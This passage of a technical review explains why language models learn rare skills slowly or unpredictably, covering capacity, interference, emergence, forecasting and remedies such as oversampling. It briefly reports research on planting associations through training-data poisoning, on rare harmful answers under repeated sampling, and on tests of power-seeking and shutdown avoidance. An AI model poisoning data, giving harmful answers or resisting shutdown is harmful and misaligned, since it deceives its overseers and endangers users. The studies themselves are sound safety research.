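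Huang and colleagues confirmed most of these predictions in the artificial setting. The tasks that a network learned closely matched those predicted by the utility rule. Even when training lasted a million steps instead of 100,000, networks did no better than a trivial predictor on tasks beyond their capacity. In another test, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presented many examples of it at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each group of examples but lost it before the next, while wider networks retained enough to build on.

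### Rare tasks in OLMo models

The researchers then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added one of two artificial tasks to this text. For each task they chose 100 ordinary tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of these tokens and had to predict a label for whether the first number was smaller. In modular addition, it had to predict the token for the last two digits of the sum. It trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and was tested on the other half, so memorizing pairs was not enough.

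The frequency of the added task ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or one example in every ten batches. Larger models learned the task at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did. On modular addition, only the larger models at the higher frequencies progressed from memorizing the training pairs to solving new ones.

The comparison task also helped distinguish slow learning from no learning. Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the task against its loss on ordinary text. At frequencies between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of all sizes followed nearly the same curve, and the larger ones moved along it faster. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, the smaller models left the shared curve one after another, and their loss on the task levelled off. Permanent failure would look like this, but the plateau could also end if training continued beyond the run's roughly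 50,000 steps.

The next experiment held the overall frequency constant and changed the spacing. A model received one example in every batch, or 10 examples every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Longer gaps led to a higher loss on the task. Forgetting between groups of examples would explain this, but so might the optimizer. With an optimizer like Adam, 100 examples in one batch may change a model less than 100 examples in separate batches. Larger models kept more of the improvement between groups, which strengthens the case for forgetting.

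Finally, the researchers found that ordinary text disturbed the neurons most involved in the comparison task much more in the 20-million-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve performance on the task, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged 0.10 in the smaller model and varied between batches by about 0.09. In the larger model, it averaged almost exactly zero and varied by about 0.02.

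Much of this difference may arise because random directions are closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions, and each layer of the larger model passes on about ten times as many numbers as a layer of the small one. This is consistent with the explanation, since a larger model would avoid interference by having more directions available. But it means the measurement alone can't show that interference caused the small model to fail.

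Huang and colleagues present their account as one of several reasons larger models learn more, along with greater expressive power and more efficient use of examples. They did not test the largest language models or models trained for unusually long. They made their tasks about as frequent as tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, so tasks that are much rarer might behave differently.

### Is the limit capacity or interference?

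The two theories agree closely on what a fully trained model retains. In both, a rare skill must be worth more than the least valuable thing it would replace. Gu and colleagues measure that value per bit, and Huang and colleagues measure it per neuron. Interference during training removes whatever falls below that threshold.

Some of this loss is unavoidable when a model is short of capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models first on English and then on Spanish. During the Spanish training, they penalized changes in the model's predictions on text like its earlier training data. With this penalty, a model that had seen only 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. A 6-million-parameter model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. Without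 the penalty, even models with spare capacity forgot, so forgetting alone doesn't prove that a model has run out of capacity.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) disputes the capacity explanation of the biography thresholds. It argues that competing data reverses partial progress on a rare pattern, and that this reversal outweighs the progress when the pattern is below a critical concentration in each training step. Learning would then be too slow to happen in practice, even if learning the biographies would lower the model's loss.

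Researchers could separate these explanations by teaching a small model the biographies first and then training it on a mixture with a ratio of 0.2. If the biographies aren't worth the capacity they take up, the model should gradually lose them. If the obstacle only prevents the model from starting to learn them, the model should retain them.

### When the number of examples matters and when their share does

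Under the 1/p rule, a model needs a fixed number of examples of a skill, however much other data lies between them. In the biography experiments, the share of biographies in the training data mattered far more than this rule predicts. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model at three ratios, adjusting the length of training so that the model saw each biography the same number of times at every ratio.

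| Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Times the model saw each biography | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 billion | about 400 | 87% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | about 400 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |

The share also mattered in larger models with much rarer insertions. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized the inserted text less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. The larger dataset put the copies five times further apart and made each a smaller part of what the model had to learn, so the result fits both interference and competition for capacity.

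By contrast, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters needed about the same number of documents to learn a simple planted association, even though those documents' share of the training data fell more than twentyfold as the models grew.

Model size can partly reconcile this with the other results. The larger models in that comparison also had more data, roughly in proportion to their size. If the critical frequency falls as 1/M^1.15 while the data grows in proportion to M, the critical number of appearances falls only as 1/M^0.15. It would then fall by a factor of only about 1.6 over a twentyfold increase in model size, and so would look nearly constant. Someone who enlarges the model and the data together would therefore conclude that the number of appearances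 matters, while someone who enlarges only the data would conclude that the frequency does.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of documents needed also changed little when the amount of other data varied fourfold for a model of fixed size. The nature of the skill probably matters as well. Utility is frequency times strength, so a simple pattern that greatly affects the loss whenever it appears can be worth learning even if it is very rare. Hundreds of thousands of unrelated biographies reduce the loss much less for each bit the model stores. The number of examples is probably a better guide than their share of the data when a skill is simple and the model has capacity to spare. The share matters more when the model is small for its data or the skill takes up a lot of capacity.

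Timing also matters, so the count and the share may not be enough to determine the outcome. When Wei and colleagues inserted all the copies in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not retained them. When they inserted the same copies in the last quarter, the model memorized more than it did with the copies spread over the whole run.

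## Can one predict whether a rare capability will appear?

Researchers can sometimes predict the order in which models will learn a set of skills and, in artificial tasks, roughly how much training each skill will take. Predicting whether a given model will learn a given rare skill is much harder. When a model is barely large enough for a skill, or its data contains barely enough examples, the same training can succeed or fail by chance.

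A skill can emerge reliably in three senses:

- Across random seeds: a developer who repeats the training with new random starting parameters and a new order of examples gets the skill every time. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices.
- Across model sizes: once models of one size have the skill, larger ones have it too, and smaller models give some warning of the size at which it will appear.
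- Across examples: a model that can handle some examples of the skill can handle nearly all of them.

A skill may be reliable in only one of these senses. For instance, every training run might produce a model that can add long numbers, but each model might get only one sum in three right.

### Why the average loss reveals so little

Developers can forecast the average loss of a large model fairly well, but it hardly changes when the model learns one rare skill. Suppose that one token in ten million requires the skill and that learning it lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 5 nats. A nat is the unit of loss when the formula uses natural logarithms. A drop of 5 nats makes the correct token about 150 times as probable, for example 90% instead of 0.6%. The model has gone from failure to near mastery, but its average loss has fallen by only

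(1/10,000,000) × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats

Chance differences in loss between training runs are far larger than the effect of the skill. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), the losses of a 50-million-parameter model trained with five different seeds had a standard deviation of 2.7 × 10⁻³, about 5,400 times that effect. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports about 8 × 10⁻³ for a larger model trained on much less data. Averaging over n runs divides this noise by √n, so it would take about 29 million runs to reduce the smaller figure to the size of the effect.

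A direct test would be easier, because a 5-nat drop in loss would be obvious on a hundred tokens that require the skill. But someone has to know which skill to test. Learning ten thousand such skills would lower the average loss by 0.005 nats, so researchers might be able to predict from a loss forecast that a larger model will learn many rare skills, but not which ones.

For common abilities, the loss is a much better guide. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 test datasets, regardless of their size or how long they were trained. One would expect this if models acquire skills in a common order, because the loss would then indicate how far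 through that order a model has progressed.

Even so, on four of the datasets, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Anyone extrapolating from models with a higher loss would have predicted that larger models would fail too.

Loss can also fail to track ability when a skill is very rare. Huang and colleagues saw this in their smaller OLMo models when each batch contained only one example of the added task.

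### What small models can and cannot show

Experiments on small models take little compute and can predict the loss of somewhat larger ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. This worked well only when they tried 256 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not fit a reliable scaling law. Extrapolating much further was unreliable even with careful tuning, because small sampling errors grew into large differences.

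Developers can forecast a model's loss accurately and still fail to predict its abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that performance scaled reliably on as few as 39% of tasks. They also point out that models with equal loss have similar abilities only if their training data is the same. Small models are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a developer adds or removes examples of a rare skill.

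Model capacity also makes prediction difficult. If a skill can be learned only above a certain model size, every smaller model will fail, so their failures don't show whether the next larger model will learn the skill or no model ever will.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a chosen task, can help distinguish these cases. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes how Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task so that the ability emerged at smaller sizes, then used the shift to predict when it would emerge without fine-tuning. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) interprets this to mean that the small models may have had enough capacity for the task but seen too few examples of it.

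### Forecasts that succeeded

The most precise forecasts come from work on sparse parity. Nam and colleagues estimated the slowdown, the threshold of 800 examples and the four neurons per skill from networks trained on one skill. They then used these figures, without further fitting, to predict how networks would learn five skills with a = 1.6.

The most common of the five skills makes up 59% of the examples and the rarest 4.5%. By this method, a network should need a training set of about 1,350 examples to learn the most common skill and about 17,700 to learn the rarest. It should need 20 neurons to learn all five. Averaged over at least ten runs, the networks roughly matched the predictions for training time, data and neurons. The results varied most between runs when the number of neurons limited learning.

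Such forecasts aren't possible for ordinary text, because nobody has a list of its skills and their frequencies.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined whether real language models learn skills in a predictable order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a word into capital letters, and 38 that combined several operations, such as translating a word into French and then capitalizing it. They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points during training.

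The study ranked the tasks for each model by when the model first reached 80% accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means that two models learned the tasks in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. The average was only about 0.5 when emergence was instead defined as reaching a certain fraction of the model's own best score. Combined tasks usually emerged no earlier than their components, but 22 of 76 cases were exceptions.

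Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would change during training. They represented each task by the model's average internal activity while performing it, and estimated the accuracy curve for one task from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The mean R², the share of the variation that the prediction accounted for, was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. When they based the predictions on only the simple tasks, the average error rose by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1.

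This method cannot yet predict a new capability. It uses only the model's activity on questions it answered correctly, so the model must already have some of the ability. It also relies on the model's accuracy on other tasks at the same point in training, so it does not forecast later performance. The researchers left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed, mostly ones that involved reversing words and stayed near zero, so they did not test whether the method could predict that a skill would fail to emerge.

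### When identical training gives different results

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers, varying only the random seed within each size. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test had 40. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that did so badly. A researcher who trained one network per size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on the seeds.

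The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size. No single-layer network succeeded, so there was also a minimum size. But at the smallest sizes where any run succeeded, most runs still failed, so one failed run doesn't show that a model is too small.

The share of relevant data had a similar effect. The researchers took Qwen2.5, a published language model with 500 million parameters, and reset two of its last components to random values. They then trained 80 versions on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored close to 0%. At 10%, some scored close to 0% and others 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The larger Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently scored that high at 10%.

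Guessing gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model did not answer in the required form. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the model learns a format. Also, 5% is far from rare, and resetting part of a trained model is only a substitute for training it from scratch many times.

In a third experiment, small networks learned from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The example questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Other sentences in the data favoured one rule or the other. Even when all of these other sentences favoured the correct rule, some of the 80 runs learned the wrong one.

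The researchers also compared the training losses of 80 language-model runs and found a single smooth peak, whereas a similar comparison of MMLU losses showed separate clusters. A developer watching only the training loss would not see whether a run had succeeded.

A few training runs are not enough to show that a capability emerges reliably across seeds. If each run has a 55% chance of success, all five runs in a set of five will succeed about 5% of the time.

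The three studies differ in what they varied:

| Study | Frequency in the data | Runs per setting | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Varied across five skills | At least 10 for the main network | Timing is roughly predictable |
| Liu and colleagues | Not varied or measured | One published run per model | Similar order across models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Share of relevant data varied | 80 in the data experiments | Chance decides near a threshold |

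The findings are largely compatible. Models can learn most skills in a similar order even if learning the last few depends on chance, and individual tasks can still move far in the order when the correlation is 0.81. The parity results also varied most when networks were short of neurons. On a long list of skills, some will always be close to a model's threshold, and it will be hardest to predict whether those emerge.

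The grammar experiment is harder to reconcile with the parity forecasts, because its outcomes remained random even with the most favourable data. In that experiment, two rules fitted the same example questions, whereas enough parity examples rule out every wrong answer. Repeating the 91-task study with several seeds per model and a controlled frequency for each task would show how often individual skills fail even when the order is stable.

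### Is sudden emergence an artefact of the metric?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities as emergent if small models lacked them and they appeared suddenly above a certain scale. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the scoring method. Suppose that an answer consists of 20 tokens and counts as correct only if all 20 are right. If the model gets each token right independently with the same probability, the score changes like this:

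| Probability of getting one token right | Share of answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If the ability improves steadily while the score stays near zero and then climbs, a forecaster could track the probability of each token instead of counting perfect answers.

Some jumps remain even with continuous measures. Du and colleagues recorded the probability that their models gave the correct option on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. This probability stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the same threshold as before. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, began to improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so it can improve without any gain in knowledge. With four options, a model that always gives 100% to a random option scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each option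 25% scores 0.75, and lower scores are better.

Zhao and colleagues also found separate groups of successful and failed runs when they measured loss instead of accuracy. They note that 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in a large collection of benchmarks remained emergent by Schaeffer and colleagues' own count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases.

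By contrast, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Sun and Wang examined thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no classic sharp transition on any benchmark. But a benchmark score averages over many questions, so it can improve smoothly even if models learn what each question requires quite suddenly, just as the average loss falls smoothly while the loss on individual tokens drops in steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that combining easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold. It recommends checking whether a jump remains when one uses a continuous score, changes the prompts, and separates the results by question difficulty.

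A learning curve that is smooth in principle may not help predict whether a rare skill will appear. On the long plateau of the logistic curve, the skill improves continuously, but too little for any practical test to detect.

### What a test without successes rules out

Suppose that a finished model fails all n problems in a test. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that still gives the result at least a 5% chance is the solution of

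(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model fails 300 times in a row, we can rule out a success rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. A 1% rate would still produce about 10,000 successes in a million attempts. The bound assumes that the test problems resemble those in actual use.

Here p is how often the model succeeds, not how often the skill occurs in training. A low p can mean that the model solves a few problems every time or every problem occasionally. Repeated attempts at the same problems help to distinguish the two, because a model that solves every problem occasionally will eventually solve most of them, while one that can solve only a few will keep failing at the rest.

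Repeated attempts also give a finer measurement of a model's success rate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes PassUntil, a method that uses the resulting success rates to make predictions from small models. A success rate of one in 10,000 would look like zero in most tests, but a researcher who makes 100,000 attempts can measure it and see whether it grows with model size.

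Problems differ in difficulty, which changes how quickly extra attempts pay off. Let s be the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and suppose that the share of problems with a chance below s is proportional to s^β when s is small. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with s below about 1/k, so

share of problems still unsolved ∝ k^(−β)

Making 100 times as many attempts cuts the number of unsolved problems to a tenth if β = 0.5 and to a hundredth if β = 1.

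*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies how this exponent changes with training in a linear model. When the model has seen little data, its errors make many ordinary problems look hard, so the exponent is small. More data raises the exponent up to a limit set by the problems themselves. The exponent also rose and levelled off in two small experiments, one with human labels for images and one with school mathematics problems.

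This behavior is still a conjecture for large language models, and the theory assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer whenever one appears. But if the conjecture holds, repeated attempts will help a better-trained model more than a weaker one. Evaluators who measured the benefit on an early version and assumed the same benefit for the final model would then underestimate the final model.

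### Rare behaviour when millions of people use a model

Repeated sampling can also greatly change the results of safety tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it produced only its most likely response. When it produced 10,000 random responses to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

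An automated judge decided which responses were harmful, and with so many samples, even a very low error rate matters. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests. The experiment also measured how often the models failed to refuse, rather than whether they had a rare skill.

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such behaviour from a small test. They estimated the probability that each request would produce a specified harmful output and looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they considered more requests. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

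−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−h)

where C and h are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase. That gives about 0.2% for n = 10,000 and 1.7% for n = 100,000. A small test in which nothing happened can therefore still contain a warning.

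The researchers tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, including tests with as few as 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down.

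The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test, and both sets of requests came from the same source. Real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt to what they learn about a model. The method also extrapolates the behaviour of one finished model, so it can't show whether a larger model will acquire a skill that this one lacks.

### How much a negative result says about hazardous capabilities

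The value of a negative result depends on how likely the test was to find the capability if it existed. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a planned model will be able to help someone make a dangerous pathogen. They test a smaller model and don't find the ability. If the smaller model had a 20% chance of showing the ability if the planned model will have it, and no chance otherwise, their estimate should fall from 50% to 44%. If they instead test the finished model with a method that detects the ability 95% of the time when it is present, a negative result should lower the estimate to about 5%.

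A capability's absence in a smaller model is often weak evidence that a larger model will lack it, because the capability may appear only above a certain size, and one run may have failed by chance. Failing a short test is also weak evidence, because the model may succeed too rarely for the test to catch it. Neither problem is a reason to assume that the capability is present. Evaluators learn more from a negative result if they test the model they intend to release, allow many attempts at each problem and try fine-tuning the model on relevant examples first.

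## What makes rare skills easier to learn?

The best way to help a model learn a rare skill depends on why it is learning the skill slowly. The model may see too few examples, use its capacity on something more valuable, or lack a common ability that the rare skill builds on. Even removing data can help. In one experiment, a model that had learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies learned about 40% of the facts after researchers removed nearly half of the biographies.

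### Showing rare examples more often

A developer can oversample a rare skill by drawing its examples w times as often, or reweight it by multiplying the loss on its examples by w. Either method multiplies the skill's share of the average gradient by about w. But *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) shows that reweighting can make the updates much noisier.

Suppose one example in 10,000 needs the skill and w is 100. In batches of 256, oversampling puts two or three examples of the skill into a typical batch. With reweighting, about 39 batches in 40 still contain none, and when an example does appear, its gradient is multiplied by 100.

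Adam can completely cancel the effect of a loss weight, because a weight of 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of Adam's step by 100. If the skill has its own parameter, the average step stays at 0.16η with reweighting but rises to about 0.85η with oversampling. In a real network, skills share parameters, so the loss weight still has some effect.

Reweighting has a mixed record in image classification. *Comparing Importance Sampling Based Methods for Mitigating the Effect of Class Imbalance* (2024) multiplied the loss on rare labels in a collection of satellite images by factors from 1.5 to 10 and found no consistent trend in accuracy. One difficulty is that an image can have several labels, so giving more weight to an image of slash-and-burn farming also gives more weight to the common label "primary" if the image has that label too. The same would happen with any skill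 that appears only alongside common ones.

Oversampling risks overfitting, because the model repeatedly trains on the same few examples. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), which describes a speech model for Chinese dialects, uses a compromise. It samples a dataset of n recordings in proportion to n^c, where c is between 0 (all datasets equally often) and 1 (in proportion to size). At c = 0.5, a dialect with 10,000 times less data than Mandarin is sampled 100 times less often. The model then trains on each recording in that dialect 100 times as often as on a Mandarin one, rather than 10,000 times as often, as it would at c = 0.

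Extra exposures also do little good if something else in training keeps erasing them. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step to discourage memorization. Adding a decay of strength λ to the equation for a single skill gives

ds/dt = η × [p(s* − s) − λs], which settles at s = s* × p / (p + λ)

With λ = 0.001, a skill with p = 0.1 reaches 99% of full strength, but one with p = 0.0001 never gets beyond 9%.

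An experiment in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) supports the same conclusion. The networks had to add the values of three handwritten characters, and some kinds of character appeared exactly once in training. Networks that memorized the training data could handle new problems containing two of these rare characters if they processed each image separately before combining the results. Networks with strong weight decay did much worse, as did networks that processed all three images together.

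### Learning more facts from less data

Raising one source's share of the training data means the model trains less on everything else. When Gu and colleagues made biographies 30% of the data for a 410-million-parameter model, its loss on web text rose by 0.05 and its accuracy on five general tests fell by about 2%, slightly more than they considered acceptable. The model still recalled almost none of the biographies.

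They then held the share at 20% and removed people at random. The exposure counts below are based on the run's length of 32 billion tokens.

| People kept | Times the model saw each biography | Facts recalled, out of the full set | Facts recalled about the people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | near 0% | near 0% |
| 62.5% | 80 | near 0% | near 0% |
| 56.25% | 89 | 39.8% | 71% |
| 50% | 100 | 37.5% | 75% |
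| 25% | 200 | 23.5% | 94% |

To see why removing data can help, let g(f) be the share of facts that a model learns if it sees each one f times. A budget of F exposures divided among S facts gives f = F/S, so

number of facts learned = S × g(F/S) = F × g(f)/f

The best number of facts to keep is the one that maximizes g(f)/f. The model learned almost nothing from 80 exposures but most of the facts from 89, so this ratio peaks just above the threshold. If the model had learned most from the first few exposures, the ratio would be largest when f is small, and removing facts would only do harm.

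Keeping 56.25% of the people works best. Keeping 62.5% loses nearly all of the benefit, while keeping 50% lowers the result by only about two percentage points. A developer who doesn't know the exact threshold is therefore safer removing too many people than too few.

However, the model learns nothing about the people removed. Gu and colleagues' other remedy keeps everyone but repeats the most important facts in very few words. To test it, they further trained an existing 410-million-parameter model on data that included real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, which made up 10% of the total. They added lines that gave only a person's name, birth date and occupation, and kept the combined share of biographies and added lines at 10%.

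When these short lines totaled a tenth of the length of the original biographies, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned 4 times as many facts. When they totaled 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. Removing half of the biographies instead led the model to learn 4 times as many. The short lines work so well because they use few tokens, but someone has to decide which facts go into them, and the model gets slightly less practice on the rest of each biography.

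### Practising on a few examples first

In the biography experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, a model's performance plateaued until it developed the attention patterns that connect a name to its facts. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people in the training data. If the model needs fewer people only at the start, removing the rest permanently is wasteful, so they tried a warm-up in which the model trained on a subset of the people for a while and then on everyone equally.

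With 128,000 people and 16,000 training steps, the model with a warm-up recalled 94.9% of the facts. To test whether a smaller population alone would work as well, the researchers trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout. It recalled 97.7% of the facts about them, which is 63.3% of the facts about all 128,000. So when the obstacle is a plateau, restricting the population temporarily works much better than restricting it permanently. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the obstacle was instead that the rest of the data competed with the biographies throughout training.

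In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) worked out why repetition shortens such plateaus. In their simplest task, only one token in a sequence matters, and the model has to learn both which token to attend to and how to turn it into an answer. It gets little training signal for either part until it has made progress on the other.

Suppose that each token is a list of m numbers, and that the same token fills the important place in a share q of the examples. The model can then learn the answer for that token early, which shows it where to look. The plateau becomes shorter by a factor of about

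√(q²m + (1 − q)²)

With m = 64 and q = 0.3, this factor is 2.5. The model leaves the plateau sooner even on tests without repetition, much as common skills help it learn rare ones in the task with hidden signs.

They also trained transformers to look up a token's partner from earlier in the sequence. Repeating certain tokens more often across examples made the ability emerge up to twice as fast, and repeating the relevant token within a sequence made it emerge up to four times as fast. But too much repetition led the transformers to learn strategies that failed on the test. For example, if the relevant token appears several times in a sequence, a model can succeed by choosing the most frequent partner. The theory also implies that repetitive data slows learning in the long run, so repetition is best limited to early training.

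A curriculum can instead begin with problems that need fewer skills. A problem that needs only one skill provides a full training signal for that skill from the start, even if the skill is rare. With the curriculum that Wang and colleagues tried, the transformer eventually learned to compose four rearrangements under uniform sampling, which it had not managed without it.

Even then, the loss went through the plateaus that power-law sampling shortened, perhaps because a network that knows every rearrangement must still learn to apply one to the result of another. This kind of curriculum needs a supply of short problems, and ordinary text is not sorted by the number of skills it requires.

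### Fine-tuning on rare facts and methods

Developers can also fine-tune the model after the main training on what it missed. This works much better for material that already appeared in the main training. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on facts about 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the others. The model learned the facts about these 8,000 almost perfectly but recalled only about half of the facts about the other 120,000. Fine-tuning on the 120,000 raised that share to nearly 70% without a sudden loss of other knowledge.

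A model fine-tuned on people it had never seen, by contrast, lost much of its existing knowledge within a few hundred steps and learned the new facts only slowly. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention behaved the same way, so the new facts probably overwrote old ones in the feed-forward layers. A developer who plans to teach rare facts later may therefore benefit from including at least a few examples of them in the main training.

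Seeing more worked solutions may help a model learn methods that carry over to other kinds of problems. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on solutions to mathematical problems with a copy trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on twelve reasoning tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tests. The gap on those tests nearly closed with 39,000 correct solutions, and closed completely with 138,000 solutions, of which about 98,000 had wrong final answers.

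The researchers had another language model label the methods in each solution to find out what the larger datasets added. It identified 138 methods, a few of them common and many rare. More of the rarest fifth of methods appeared at least 100 times in the larger datasets. Models trained on the larger datasets also used these rare methods more often in two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and answered more questions correctly using them.

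This link is only a correlation, because a larger dataset also gives more practice at common methods. A stricter test would replace the solutions that use rare methods with the same number of solutions that use common methods.

### Does reinforcement learning strengthen rare solutions?

Hou and colleagues also proved that, in a very simple transformer, reinforcement learning makes all correct methods equally likely, whereas fine-tuning neglects methods that are rare in its data. But their proof assumes training can calculate the average reward over every possible answer. In practice, a model can learn only from the solutions it produces.

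A widely used algorithm called GRPO has the model write a group of solutions to each problem and then makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. "Rare" here refers to the model's own output rather than to its training data. Suppose that 1% of the model's attempts use an unusual correct method, 50% use a common correct one and 49% are wrong. A group of N attempts contains both right and wrong answers but misses the unusual method with probability

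0.99^N − 0.5^N − 0.49^N

This probability is 49% for a group of 2, 92% for 8, 72% for 32 and 8% for 256. Training on such a group strengthens the common method, and because probabilities add up to one, the unusual method may become rarer. *F-GRPO* (2026) derives the same rise and fall with group size, and shows that the probability of unsampled correct solutions can shrink even as the model's overall success rate grows.

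Unusual methods are at a disadvantage even when they appear. If four correct solutions in a group use one method and a fifth uses another, the more common method gets four times the credit. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO rarely reinforced low-probability correct solutions, and suggested that the optimizer, rather than the objective, was responsible. Its remedy lowers the reward for a correct solution by up to a quarter, with larger reductions for more probable solutions.

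*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) instead groups the correct solutions by method and shifts credit towards the rarer groups. This improved results on a mathematics competition, especially when the model had many attempts, but lengthened training by 6%. The modification in *F-GRPO* needed no extra computation. With eight solutions sampled per problem during training, it raised the share of mathematical problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. The gains with two similar algorithms were 3.2 and 3.6 percentage points.

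Ordinary reinforcement learning with small groups tends to neglect correct solutions that the model rarely produces. Good results on other reasoning tests are consistent with this, since a method that is rare on one problem may be common on another. But changing how training assigns credit cannot strengthen a method that the model never tries, so the model first needs examples of that method from elsewhere.

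### Generated data can lose the tail

Training on text written by other models can make rare skills rarer still. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, identify two ways in which this happens. A model can pass on only the skills it has learned itself, and many systems also exclude improbable words when they generate text. Either effect cuts off the tail at some rank k. If the original skills follow a power law with exponent a above 1, a model trained on T generated examples has an error of roughly

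T^(−(a−1)/a) + k^(−(a−1))

The second term doesn't shrink as T grows. With a = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the missing skills make up 2.4% of the original draws, and more generated data helps little after about 32,000 (k^a) examples. If each generation of models learns from the output of the last, the loss accumulates.

The tail can also become thinner without disappearing. Developers often generate text at a low "temperature", τ, which favours probable words. This changes a power law with exponent a into one with exponent a/τ. At τ = 0.9, an exponent of 1.5 becomes 1.67, and halving the error on the original data takes about 10 times as many examples instead of 8.

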